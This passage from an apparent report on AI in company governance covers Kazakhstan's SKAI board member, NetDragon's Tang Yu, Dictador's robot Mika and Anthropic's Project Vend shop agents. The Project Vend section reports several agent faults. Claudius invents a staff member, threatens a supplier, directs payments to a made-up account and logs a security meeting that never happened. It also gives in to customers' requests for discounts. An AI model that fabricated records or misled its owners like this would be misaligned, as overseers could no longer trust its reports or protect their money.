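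- The second prefers a partner, then waiting, then expanding.
- The third prefers waiting, then expanding, then a partner.

A three-member board might prefer expanding to taking a partner, taking a partner to waiting, and waiting to expanding, each by two votes to one. If the board votes on two of these options first and then votes between the winner and the third, the third will win. Such cycles are rare, but when one occurs, software that plans the agenda can decide the outcome without having a vote.

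The order of speaking has a similar effect. If the software's analysis is presented first, the directors who speak next are responding to it. Benioff asked for Einstein's forecast last, so his executives had to commit to their views before hearing it and he could see where they differed from it. The drawback was that the forecast was the last thing he heard before making up his mind.

### Groupthink and artificial dissent

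Mark Freebairn of Odgers worries that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand. Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose five directors read a long set of papers separately, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a buried risk. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If all five instead read only an AI summary that has a 60% chance of including the risk, each director is twice as likely to know about it. But the board's chance falls to 60%, because if the summary omits the risk, they all miss it.

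With the same numbers, a summary helps if the directors read it as well as the papers. If its omissions are unrelated to theirs, the chance that the board notices rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7⁵, or 93%. The danger comes from replacing separate reading with a shared source. IHC presents sharing as a benefit. It told Reddy that Aiden helped in "aligning different perspectives", made decisions more cohesive, and was "not designed to engage in arguments".

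Stafford replies that AI can raise objections that nobody else wants to raise. A director who attacks the chief executive's favourite deal may damage their own career, a risk that a chatbot doesn't face. The International Bar Association reports that researchers who brought AI into executive meetings at the Austrian company Giesswein found it helped most by interrupting habits of thought and slowing decisions down.

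This is a good use of the technology, with limits. When a program argues against every deal, the fact that it objects to one tells the board nothing. Only its particular arguments can be useful, and someone has to judge whether they are any good. The program also can't press a point over several meetings, vote no or resign. Directors may object less themselves if they feel that the software has done the arguing for them, and the board would then be relying for dissent on a program that has no vote and that it can switch off. The person who writes the prompt also has some power. A chief executive who privately asks AI to play an activist investor learns where the company is vulnerable and can decide whether to tell the rest of the board.

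## A voting seat on a board: SKAI at Kazakhstan's Samruk-Kazyna

In September 2025 the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), to the board of its sovereign wealth fund. Unlike VITAL, SKAI joined the board through a formal decision by the fund's owner, which the fund reported to the stock exchange. The fund has not published any of SKAI's votes or the reasons for them. SKAI's vote could change a result only when the human directors were almost evenly split. Lawyers dispute whether software can hold the seat.

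Samruk-Kazyna is much larger than the companies that ran the earlier experiments. It owns or controls Kazakhstan's main oil and gas, uranium, railway, electricity and telecoms companies. The group employed more than 254,000 people in 2025 and had revenue of about $36 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*.

### From a vacancy to a first meeting

The government is the fund's only shareholder and elects its directors. On 25 September 2025 it removed Kanat Sharlapayev, the president's economic aide, which left six people on the board (Kazakhstan Stock Exchange, *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed*, 2025). They were the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, who chairs the board; the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov; and four independent directors. The government elected SKAI the next day.

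SKAI was probably added to the board without replacing anyone, although the timing suggests that it took a human's seat. Sharlapayev's seat had previously belonged to another adviser to the president. In December the government elected Yerbolat Dossayev, deputy head of the presidential administration (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), and after he left, it elected another presidential aide, Nurlan Baibazarov, in April 2026. SKAI kept its seat throughout.

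On 2 October the fund presented SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. Zhakupov called the appointment "a quantum leap" in the launch announcement, Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). IT specialists who spoke to Fergana News called it a publicity stunt, although one thought well-structured training data could make the system useful.

SKAI first took part in a board meeting that month, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI contributed purchasing figures, reporting that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75% to 721 billion tenge. Birchall reports that Zhakupov said SKAI "voted on all the items". The board ended by telling managers to finish infrastructure projects on time and do more for domestic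 producers. But the prime minister had already raised the subject of domestic producers, so the instruction doesn't show that SKAI influenced anyone.

The 75% is consistent with the published totals, but another figure looks wrong. The fund compared 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025 to 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier, and the earlier figures would mean fewer contracts than producers. The same numbers appear in the government's own account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, which also claims that SKAI's accuracy reduces "the influence of human factors". The mistake may be a typing error unrelated to SKAI, but apparently nobody used SKAI to check the figures, although it is supposed to be good at this.

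Spending rose by 75% while the number of suppliers fell from 516 to 497, so the average supplier received about 82% more. There may be a good reason, such as a few very large orders, but a sceptical director could also have asked why, and neither account mentions anyone doing so.

### What the system runs on

SKAI is built on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. The fund has uploaded its internal rules, national regulations and the material on every matter the board has considered since 2008. It hasn't explained how SKAI gets from these documents to a vote, but systems of this kind usually work in two steps. Software first searches the stored documents for passages related to the agenda item. It then gives the model those passages, the new board paper and instructions, and the model writes a recommendation. A person or a further rule must then turn the recommendation into a yes or no vote.

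The wording of its instructions could change SKAI's answer, as with other language models. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people would set SKAI's prompts and that outsiders would never learn the wording.

Seventeen years of past decisions are useful for checking consistency. A director who joined last year may not know that the board rejected a similar pipeline in 2014, but a search would find that decision in seconds. The archive is a poor guide to whether a decision is wise, however. If the board has usually approved what managers proposed, a system that follows precedent will usually approve it too.

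The fund stresses security. SKAI runs in a closed system on Al Farabium, a supercomputer operated by Kazakhtelecom, so the board's papers stay in the country. But Kazakhtelecom is one of the fund's portfolio companies, so the board oversees the company that runs the hardware for one of its members. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* dates the supercomputer's launch to October 2025, after the government had elected SKAI.

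SKAI is also the name of a wider set of AI assistants that the fund is developing for its managers. They cover seven areas, including procurement, finance and investments, and the fund plans to combine them in a single assistant. If managers use SKAI to prepare an investment proposal and SKAI then votes on it, the same system takes part in both proposing and approving the investment, which Fama and Jensen treat as separate functions. Using separate copies of the model wouldn't solve the problem, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. The fund has not explained how separate the board member is from the assistants.

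### Six meetings without a published vote

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, the fund's account of its board's work in 2025, lists SKAI as attending six of a possible seven meetings. The most likely explanation for the missed meeting is that the board met once between SKAI's election and its first appearance in October. Dossayev, who joined on 20 December, missed all three meetings held in the last days of the year.

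Searches of the fund's releases and reports found no record of how SKAI voted on any matter, why it voted that way, or whether it ever dissented. This would be normal for a human director, since companies seldom publish individual votes. But the fund presented SKAI as a way to make its governance more transparent, and it could release SKAI's recommendations on routine matters without revealing commercial secrets. Even a count of how often SKAI disagreed with the majority would help, because if it never did, its vote would have added nothing so far.

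SKAI also does not sit on the committees that do much of the detailed work. The Audit Committee consists of three of the independent directors. It met 20 times in 2025 and reviewed 51 matters, including internal controls, compliance and the annual accounts. Neither its membership nor that of the committee on appointments and pay changed during the year. Reviewing long financial documents is one of the tasks software does best, so SKAI might have been more useful as an adviser to the Audit Committee than as a voting member of the full board.

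### Whether software can hold the seat

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies seems to bar SKAI from board membership. *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) quotes Article 54(1) of the law: "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person", meaning a human being.

In reply, the fund cited Article 8(1) of the separate statute that governs Samruk-Kazyna in a letter to QAMS, an association of minority shareholders. The article provides that the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. The fund's implied argument is that this special law overrides the general one, so the government may elect anyone or anything it chooses.

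Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, finds two weaknesses in the fund's reading. First, the fund's statute provides that the general company law applies unless the statute states otherwise, and the statute has no rule on who is eligible. Article 8(1) covers only who elects the directors. The government can obey both laws by electing humans, so the laws do not conflict. Second, the fund's reading would let the government elect another company as a director, which Kazakhstan's general company law does not allow.

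The fund's own reporting also weakens its position. In *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability report for 2025, Samruk-Kazyna says that its criteria for electing directors follow the law on joint-stock companies. It is hard to see how those criteria can bind the fund if the rule about natural persons does not.

The country's financial regulator also considers the appointment unlawful, according to Birchall, but searches found no statement from the regulator itself, so its reasoning and any plans to act are unknown. A new law on artificial intelligence has not ended the dispute. The president signed it on 17 November 2025 and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *Президент подписал Закон «Об искусственном интеллекте»* (2025). Ospanov still relied on Article 54(1) a month after the signing, and Birchall reported the regulator's objection ten months after the law took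 effect.

The published arguments against the appointment are much stronger than those for it. The government could settle the matter by asking parliament to amend Article 54(1) or to add an exception to the fund's statute.

### Ballots, quorum and challenges

Even if the government could lawfully elect SKAI, the software would have to vote in a way the law recognises. This is hardest in absentee voting, when directors return written ballots without gathering. Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were held by absentee vote and five in person. SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one was an absentee vote, and probably several were.

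Someone presumably had to upload the papers, run the system and submit its vote. Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions to others, and Ospanov warns that a court could regard the operator's work as delegation. The fund could answer that the operator merely passes on SKAI's decision. That defence is plausible if the software produces a clear yes or no and a log records it, but it fails if the operator can reword the prompt and rerun the system until it gives the answer they want.

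An absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part. Suppose the quorum is more than half of the members. A board of six humans then needs four ballots, with or without SKAI as a seventh member. If only three humans and SKAI reply, the decision is valid only if SKAI counts as a member. This probably didn't happen in 2025, because attendance figures show at least five of the six long-serving human directors took part in every meeting after SKAI joined.

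Ospanov describes two ways to challenge a board decision in court under Article 58 of the company law. A director who was absent or voted against the decision can challenge it if the board breached the required procedure. A shareholder can challenge it if it broke the law or the charter and harmed the shareholder's or the company's interests. Neither challenge is likely at Samruk-Kazyna for now, because the government that elected SKAI is the only shareholder and the directors also owe their seats to it. The minority investors whom QAMS represents own shares in the fund's listed subsidiaries, not in the fund itself, so they can't bring either challenge.

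The greater danger is that someone will later use the defect to challenge a decision. The board approves bond issues, large borrowings and the purchase or sale of stakes in other companies. A future government that regretted selling a stake might argue that the sale was invalid because one of the directors who approved it was not a person. Its case would be weak if all six humans had voted in favour, since the sale would have passed without SKAI, though a court might still find the faulty procedure enough to overturn it. The case would be much stronger if the humans had split three to three, because SKAI's vote would have decided the outcome.

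Ospanov advises investors who do deals with the group to ask for a written promise of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision because of SKAI. Buyers of the fund's securities may want written confirmation from the fund and the authorities that such decisions are lawful. If investors follow this advice, each promise of compensation they obtain is a liability the fund takes on because of SKAI, even if nobody ever sues.

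### From independent director to pilot

The fund's description of SKAI has become more modest. According to Ospanov, the notice to the stock exchange in September 2025 called SKAI an independent director. The October launch announcement called it a "digital independent member". The fund's annual report lists SKAI as a member and gives the title of independent director only to four of the humans. By the middle of 2026, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* (2026) described SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis". The text is part of the draft document that Kazakhstan Temir Zholy, the national railway owned by the fund, prepared for a share listing in Hong Kong.

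The first description, of SKAI as independent, was the least accurate. An independent director is supposed to have no ties to the company that could affect their judgement. SKAI belongs to the fund, runs on a subsidiary's computers and works from documents the fund supplies. It has no career or bank account that anyone could threaten, which is a kind of independence, but whoever controls its instructions can change its behaviour directly.

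The railway may have chosen its wording out of legal caution, since investors can bring claims against a company if its listing document is misleading. Calling SKAI "additional" suggests that the human members form a complete board without it. It is unclear from the wording whether SKAI's vote still counts, and the railway did not explain what the pilot is testing, how long it will last or what result would end it.

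### How often one vote decides

The fund's board decides by simple majority. Its six human members and SKAI have one vote each, so a proposal needs four votes to pass. If four or more humans are in favour, it passes however SKAI votes, and if two or fewer are in favour, it fails even with SKAI's support. SKAI's vote decides the outcome only when the humans split three to three.

Suppose each human votes yes with probability *p*, independently of the others. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six vote yes, so the chance of a three–three split is

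20 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)³.

If every vote is a coin toss, the chance that SKAI casts the deciding vote is 31%. Board votes are rarely that uncertain, because managers usually bring proposals they expect to pass. At *p* = 0.95, the chance falls to 0.2%, or about one vote in 470. The board considered 79 matters in 2025. At that rate, SKAI would cast the deciding vote about once every six years.

For much of 2026 the board had seven humans, so with SKAI there were eight votes and a proposal needed five to pass. SKAI's vote would decide the outcome if four humans were in favour and three against. The table assumes that a tie defeats the proposal.

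| Chance that each human votes yes | SKAI pivotal with six humans | SKAI pivotal with seven humans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 80% | 8.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Real directors do not vote independently of one another. The prime minister chairs this board and the government can remove any member, so the humans probably agree even more often than the table implies. If they did divide, it might be in blocs. With six humans, the prime minister and the chief executive could vote against the four independent directors, and SKAI's vote would not change the result.

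A split between blocs among the seven human directors could be much closer. The prime minister, the president's aide and the chief executive would lose four to three if the four independent directors opposed them. Some companies give the chair a casting vote to break ties. If Samruk-Kazyna's charter did so, SKAI's support would bring the three level at four to four, and the prime minister, as chair, could then carry the proposal. SKAI's vote rarely matters when the directors agree, but it could let the government's side overrule all four independent directors in the kind of dispute they are there for. There is no sign that this has happened, but the possibility makes control of SKAI's instructions more important than the percentages suggest.

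SKAI's advice probably has more influence than its vote. Directors who vote by absentee ballot read the papers alone and don't hear one another's objections. If they receive SKAI's recommendation before voting, it may be the only opinion they see besides management's. The fund hasn't disclosed whether they receive it in time.

### The detentions and the reform

On 11 November 2026 the anti-corruption service of Kazakhstan's National Security Committee detained Zhakupov, the fund's chief executive, and Yelzhas Otynshiyev, who headed the national railway, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. A court authorised their pretrial detention three days later. The authorities have not disclosed the details, and no court has found either man guilty. Forbes.kz's *Почему нужно изменить управление фондом «Самрук-Казына»* (2026) reports that senior managers of the uranium company Kazatomprom were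 also detained and that its shares came under pressure. None of the sources found for this report connects SKAI with the alleged offences.

President Tokayev ordered an overhaul of Samruk-Kazyna on 1 December, the same day the government appointed Zhenis Kassymbek as the fund's new chief executive. Tokayev told officials to prepare reforms within a month and to assess the performance of the fund's managers by 31 March 2027 (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). New procurement rules are due by 1 March. Bektenov, who has chaired the board since February 2024, had already promised stronger board oversight and better internal audits.

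Tokayev's complaints went beyond the criminal case. Garanin (2026) reports in *Токаев раскритиковал бюрократию в «Самрук-Қазына»* that the president called the boards of the fund's portfolio companies a sinecure and alleged corruption also under earlier heads of the fund. The fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and then checks itself. Deals between its own companies make up 57% of the purchases it makes without competition. State auditors also found that when the fund missed a target, it removed the target from its development plan.

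### What a reader of board papers could detect

SKAI ought to be able to find problems like the missing targets. Suppose a plan has ten targets and the fund meets seven. If managers delete the other three, the next report can show every target met, and a director who reads only that report will see nothing wrong. Software that has the older versions of the plan can compare them line by line and list the deleted targets. SKAI has the board's documents from 2008 onward, so it could probably have done this if asked, but whether anyone asked is not public.

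Other problems are visible only with information from outside the papers. An inflated price for railway equipment looks normal in a contract summary, so a director would need market prices or rival bids to notice it. The fund's SKAI Data project, which it tested with several portfolio companies in 2025, may help. The project collects production figures directly from the companies and checks them for unusual values. Head office can't edit direct feeds as easily as a written report, although the subsidiaries can still enter false data.

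A bribe or a private agreement between a manager and a supplier may not appear in any document that reaches the board. Human directors sometimes find out because an employee confides in them or a manager gives an evasive answer, and they can then ask for documents that nobody offered them. SKAI reads what the fund uploads, and the fund's managers are among the people a director is supposed to watch. For example, when the board reviewed results for January to July 2026, Zhakupov presented them and reported revenue 5% above plan, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting*.

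It would be unfair to count the detentions as a failure of SKAI in particular, because the four independent directors had more power to investigate. Three of them sat on an Audit Committee that met 20 times in a year. SKAI can vote against a proposal, but as far as is known it can't open an inquiry or speak privately to the auditors. Until prosecutors publish the allegations, outsiders can't tell whether the board papers contained any clue. Some of the problems Tokayev listed were already known. He had criticised the fund's opaque procurement as early as 2020, but nobody was both willing and able to change it.

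### SKAI's status in December 2026

SKAI was still on the board in August 2026, when the *Board of Directors* page on Samruk-Kazyna's website listed it with seven humans. On 10 November, the day before the detentions, Birchall relied on the railway's filing to describe SKAI as still on the board as a pilot. Searches found no later list of directors and no announcement about SKAI's seat.

The reform could either keep SKAI or remove it. Tokayev wants the fund to lead in adopting AI and to develop its own systems, which favours keeping SKAI. But he also complained of duplicated posts and cosmetic changes, and SKAI's best-known champion, Zhakupov, is in detention. Smolina (2026) points out in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that earlier reforms of the fund largely failed. The government is the sole shareholder, so it can end the pilot and remove SKAI without anyone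 else's consent, just as it removed Sharlapayev the day before SKAI arrived.

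## Companies that named an AI chief executive: Tang Yu and Mika

A chief executive has more power over a company's daily business than any single director, so making software the chief executive would be a bigger step than giving it a board seat like SKAI's. Two companies announced such appointments about a month apart in 2022. NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese games and education company listed in Hong Kong, named a program called Tang Yu "rotating CEO" of its main subsidiary. The rum maker Dictador then presented a robot called Mika as its chief executive. Tang Yu handles routine administration and Mika mostly represents the brand in public, while humans kept the larger decisions at both companies. Several news outlets linked Tang Yu to a rise in NetDragon's share price, but the evidence for a connection is very weak.

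### Tang Yu's work

NetDragon appointed Tang Yu in August 2022 to lead Fujian NetDragon Websoft. In a statement quoted in ThePrint's *Can AI make good CEOs?*, the company promised faster and better work, a "real-time data hub" to support decisions, and more effective risk management. It said Tang Yu would also help develop talent and keep the workplace fair.

Most of the work NetDragon has since reported is office administration. Cheng (2022) reports in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed enterprise* that by December 2022 a team of AI programs that included Tang Yu had handled more than 300,000 pending matters, issued nearly 500,000 reminders and early warnings, and completed about 1,300 internal rewards and demerits. The team also managed 90% of leave reviews. Yu Le, the head of NetDragon's digital human programme, said that when the data showed an employee working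 long hours or performing less well, Tang Yu would talk to the employee and send a report to their manager.

NetDragon (2024) dates Tang Yu's arrival, as a vice president, to 2018. If the 300,000 matters cover the four years since then, the team handled roughly 300 every working day. No human chief executive could consider that many, or would be expected to. A program that reviews leave requests has authority within a delegated limit, like the café system that reorders coffee beans. It might check how many days the employee has left and whether too many colleagues are away on the same dates, then approve the request or pass it to a manager.

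The rewards and demerits are more serious, because a demerit can presumably hurt someone's pay or career. It is unclear whether the software decides them or only processes managers' decisions. If managers usually accept its proposals, Tang Yu has real authority over junior staff but very little over the company's strategy, the reverse of what its title suggests.

NetDragon probably also reused old figures. When Tang Yu won an industry award for China's best virtual employee in April 2024, the company published the same totals as in 2022, although at 300 items a day the team would have handled about 100,000 more in the intervening sixteen months. It also credited the team with mentoring "over 40,000 colleagues annually", but Morningstar's *NetDragon Websoft Holdings Ltd* lists only 4,593 employees. Meta-Guide, a personal website, more plausibly describes the 40,000 as attendances at training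 sessions, which would be about nine a year for each employee.

NetDragon's accounts show no clear saving from all this. Administrative costs in its gaming and application business rose by 5.0% in 2023, while the business's revenue rose by 6.6%, according to the company's *Annual Report* for that year. The company did give figures for a different use of AI, in art production, where the share of tasks using it rose from 14% in the first quarter to 58% in the fourth.

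### Who ran NetDragon

NetDragon, the listed parent company, never had an AI chief executive. Its *Annual Report 2022* names Liu Luyuan as chief executive, a post he has held since 2007, and the 2023 report describes him as "in charge of overall management". All eight directors in the 2023 report are human. The chairman is Liu Luyuan's brother Liu Dejian, who founded the company.

The title was narrower than it sounded even within the subsidiary. In 2024 NetDragon described Tang Yu as rotating chief executive "of organizational affairs and strategic execution". A rotating post normally passes between colleagues after a fixed term, but Meta-Guide reports that Tang Yu held it without a break from August 2022 to at least April 2026. (The site is not reliable on every detail. It names a different chief executive for the parent than the annual reports do.)

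Four months after the appointment, Yu Le acknowledged that Tang Yu would need to accumulate data for a long time before it could learn and make decisions independently. Yet Cheng, who reported this in China Daily, also described Tang Yu as chief executive of the listed parent.

Tang Yu's appointment didn't save NetDragon the cost of a human chief executive, because the group still had to pay Liu Luyuan. Crockett (2023), in *Should we automate the CEO?*, an article for the business newsletter The Hustle, contrasted Tang Yu's salary of zero with the average of about $16 million for chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the US by revenue.

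### The share-price claim

The claim that NetDragon's shares had outperformed Hong Kong's stock market since Tang Yu's appointment also began with Crockett's article of 12 March 2023. Business Insider's *A video game company made a bot the CEO* (2023) and other outlets repeated it within days, and Columbia Business School's *Should We Automate the CEO?* (2023) repeated it too. Game World Observer's *NetDragon Websoft shares surge after appointing an AI CEO* (2023) went further and credited the appointment with helping to raise the price. WN Hub's *Shares of China's NetDragon Websoft have risen in price* also claimed a good effect on the shares.

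The outlets gave different figures for the rise. The comparison uses the Hang Seng index, which tracks the biggest companies listed in Hong Kong.

| Source | Period | NetDragon shares | Hang Seng Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThePrint | August 2022 to February 2023 | up over 18% | down 2.8% |
| Business Insider | Six months to mid-March 2023 | up 10% | no figure |
| WN Hub | Before the appointment to about March 2023 | up 7% | no figure |

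Moving the start or end date by a few weeks was enough to more than halve the gain. Even the largest figure is unremarkable for a single company. If the gap between NetDragon's yearly return and the index's has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is plausible for a fairly small company, then the standard deviation over six months is 40 ÷ √2, or about 28 points. NetDragon's lead in ThePrint's figures was about 21 points, and a lead at least that large would occur by luck about 23% of the time.

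The comparison also can't separate Tang Yu's effect from that of other events in those months. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors became enthusiastic about AI companies. Publicity about Tang Yu may have helped NetDragon benefit from this, but that would be successful marketing rather than good management by software. The shares also dropped when NetDragon reported that its revenue had shrunk by 1.5% in the second half of 2022 and its profit had fallen sharply, according to Doug Young of the business news site Bamboo Works. Tang Yu had been in the post for four of those six months.

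The index is a poor benchmark for this share anyway. Stock Analysis' *NetDragon Websoft Holdings Limited* (2026) lists a beta of 0.27, meaning the share has moved by 0.27% on average for each 1% move in the market. If that also held in 2022, a 2.8% fall in the index would predict a fall of about 0.8% in NetDragon's shares. Subtracting the market's movement therefore removes very little, and the remainder still combines the effects of the company's own news, its industry and chance.

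Investors were also valuing the whole group. About half of its 2022 revenue came from an overseas education business that sells interactive screens to schools, and Tang Yu presumably had little to do with that business.

Economists normally test such a claim with an event study. They use earlier data to estimate how the share price usually moves with the market, subtract that from its movement in the few days around the announcement, and check whether the remainder is larger than the share's ordinary daily swings. None of the articles did this. Even a clear jump would show only that investors liked the news, because they could not yet know how well Tang Yu would do the job.

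### The shares since 2023

The rise did not last. WN Hub's figures imply a price of about HK$15 before the appointment. A NetDragon stock exchange filing gives a closing price of HK$8.10 in mid-September 2026, 46% lower. Dividends, including HK$1.80 a share for 2023, made up for part of the loss. The company's market value fell from about HK$9 billion in March 2023 to HK$4.56 billion in May 2026.

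There is no sound basis for crediting Tang Yu with the rise or blaming it for the fall, since the same logic would support both. The business itself had shrunk by May 2026, when Stock Analysis showed revenue over the latest twelve months down 26% and net income down 51%.

### Mika at Dictador

Dictador, which distils rum in Cartagena, Colombia, announced Mika's appointment from Mikołów, Poland. Dictador (2022) called Mika the first AI robot to become chief executive of a global company. It dated the contract to 30 August, a few days after NetDragon's announcement, but Mika has a physical body, while Tang Yu exists mainly on screens. Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong built Mika as a more advanced version of its humanoid robot Sophia.

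According to the announcement, Mika would be the company's "official face" and a board member, responsible for the Arthouse Spirits DAO and for communicating with its members. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that pools assets and makes decisions under rules written into blockchain software. This one was for rich collectors and investors, and Dictador valued its store of old rum at more than $50 million. Members' benefits included the chance to "meet and hang out with Mika". Although the announcement made Mika responsible for the DAO, it also described the members as running the treasury.

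A year later the job looked smaller. IoT World Today's *Humanoid Robot CEO Takes the Lead at Rum Company* called Mika an "experimental CEO" whose tasks included identifying potential clients and selecting artists to design labels. Fortune (2023) reported that Mika would mainly choose artists for custom bottles, while humans still made major decisions such as hiring and firing. Marek Szoldrowski, the human president of Dictador Europe, nevertheless insisted that Mika was "definitely CEO", according to Supercar Blondie's *Humanoid robot says she's a better CEO than Musk*. He also gave reassurance that Mika would not hire or fire anyone.

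Choosing an artist could be a real decision right, depending on whether Mika picked from the whole market or from a shortlist that Dictador's staff had prepared, and on whether anyone could reject the choice. Neither IoT World Today nor Fox Business' *'Mika' becomes world's first AI human-like robot CEO* mentions an artist whom Mika chose or a client it found. In interviews the robot described its decisions as free of personal bias, but choosing art is largely a matter of taste. A Fox Business reporter noticed a "significant delay" before Mika answered questions. The channel described Mika as a research project between Hanson Robotics and Dictador, which fits the evidence better than Szoldrowski's description.

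Tang Yu does work that a chief executive would normally delegate, and Mika speaks for the company. Crockett cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that chief executives spend about 25% of their time on tasks software could do, such as reviewing financial results and forecasting trends. Oded Netzer of Columbia Business School put the share at 30–40%. Both estimates are from 2023 or earlier, and today's models can do far more. Marguerita Lane, a labour economist at the OECD, expected chief executive to be the last job automated, because someone has to be accountable, sell a vision, speak for the company and negotiate. Neither Tang Yu nor Mika can be held accountable when something goes wrong, and better software would not change that.

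### What a misleading title can cost

Such titles are easy to confuse with "chief AI officer", which normally means a human executive in charge of a company's use of AI. That person has a contract and a salary, and the company can dismiss them. An AI that holds an office has only the powers that people have configured or agreed to respect. Within two years, Tieto had both an AI in such a role, Alicia T, and a human, the AI scientist Christian Guttmann. A count of AI executives based on headlines could therefore include humans. Meta-Guide knew of no other large Chinese company that had formally made a virtual person a top executive by April 2026.

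A title that exaggerates the software's role can mislead investors about who makes decisions. An investor who believed that Tang Yu ran NetDragon might worry about software failures and pay too little attention to the two brothers who hold its top posts. They might also judge the company's skill in AI by a system that reviews leave requests. Such mistakes matter more when a company is raising money for AI. In September 2026 NetDragon proposed selling warrants, which give holders the right to buy shares at a set price. If investors exercise them all, the company expects to raise up to about HK$501 million and to spend 90% of it on its AI business.

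Regulators can treat exaggerated claims about AI, often called AI washing, as deception. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto. Delphia had told clients and the public that its AI models used clients' data to help choose investments. The commission found that the firm had not developed that capability. Delphia agreed to pay a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

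The Delphia case was about what the software did, and no AI held a title there. The same reasoning could apply to an AI chief executive if investors relied on a false account of its powers. NetDragon could say in its defence that its annual reports named the human in charge and that Yu Le had openly described Tang Yu's limits. Dictador would have more to explain if someone had joined its DAO believing that Mika managed the project, because the company had announced that the robot was responsible for it.

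## AI agents that run a business day to day: Project Vend and its successors

Since 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the startup Andon Labs have let AI agents run small real businesses. The agents have no seat on a board, but they set prices and order stock, and some also hire staff and spend money directly. This gives them more practical power than Tang Yu or Mika appears to have. Their businesses are also better evidence of how well AI manages than the announced appointments are, because a shop's accounts show whether its decisions were good. Anthropic's office shop, Project Vend, lost money at first and later had mostly profitable weeks. None of the agent-run businesses with published results in 2026 had made a profit by early December.

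### The first shop

The shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. Its instructions described it as the owner, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It started with some money, but the published instructions omit the amount.

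Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a language model can process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Its value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Other employees had wanted tungsten cubes after one asked for one as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost. It also gave discount codes to people who argued for them on Slack, and gave away some items, including a cube.

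Claudius offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, which causes a loss on any item marked up by less than a third. When one employee pointed out that Anthropic employees made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but resumed them within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

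On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah", a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. After a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting with security about an April Fool's joke, although no such meeting took place, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

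Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought that most of the faults could plausibly be fixed and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It blamed poor tools and the model's training as a helpful assistant. Training that makes a chatbot pleasant to use can lead an AI shopkeeper to lose the owner's money by agreeing to whatever customers ask.

### Newer models and an AI chief executive

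Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item. It also got software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and payment links so that customers could pay before it ordered. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

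Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, above Claudius as chief executive. Cash set sales targets, announced that all financial decisions needed its approval, and banned profit margins below 50%. After Cash started, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items.

Cash was often lenient, however. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale, so much of the generosity had moved from discounts to refunds and credits. Cash also made arithmetic mistakes. In one published message it set a quarterly target of $15,000, reported sales of $2,649.20 and put the gap at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. On some nights Cash and Claudius chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence".

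Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite its chief executive, Cash. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. For example, an engineer asked the shop to agree now on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Cash cancelled the plan after a human employee told them about the law.

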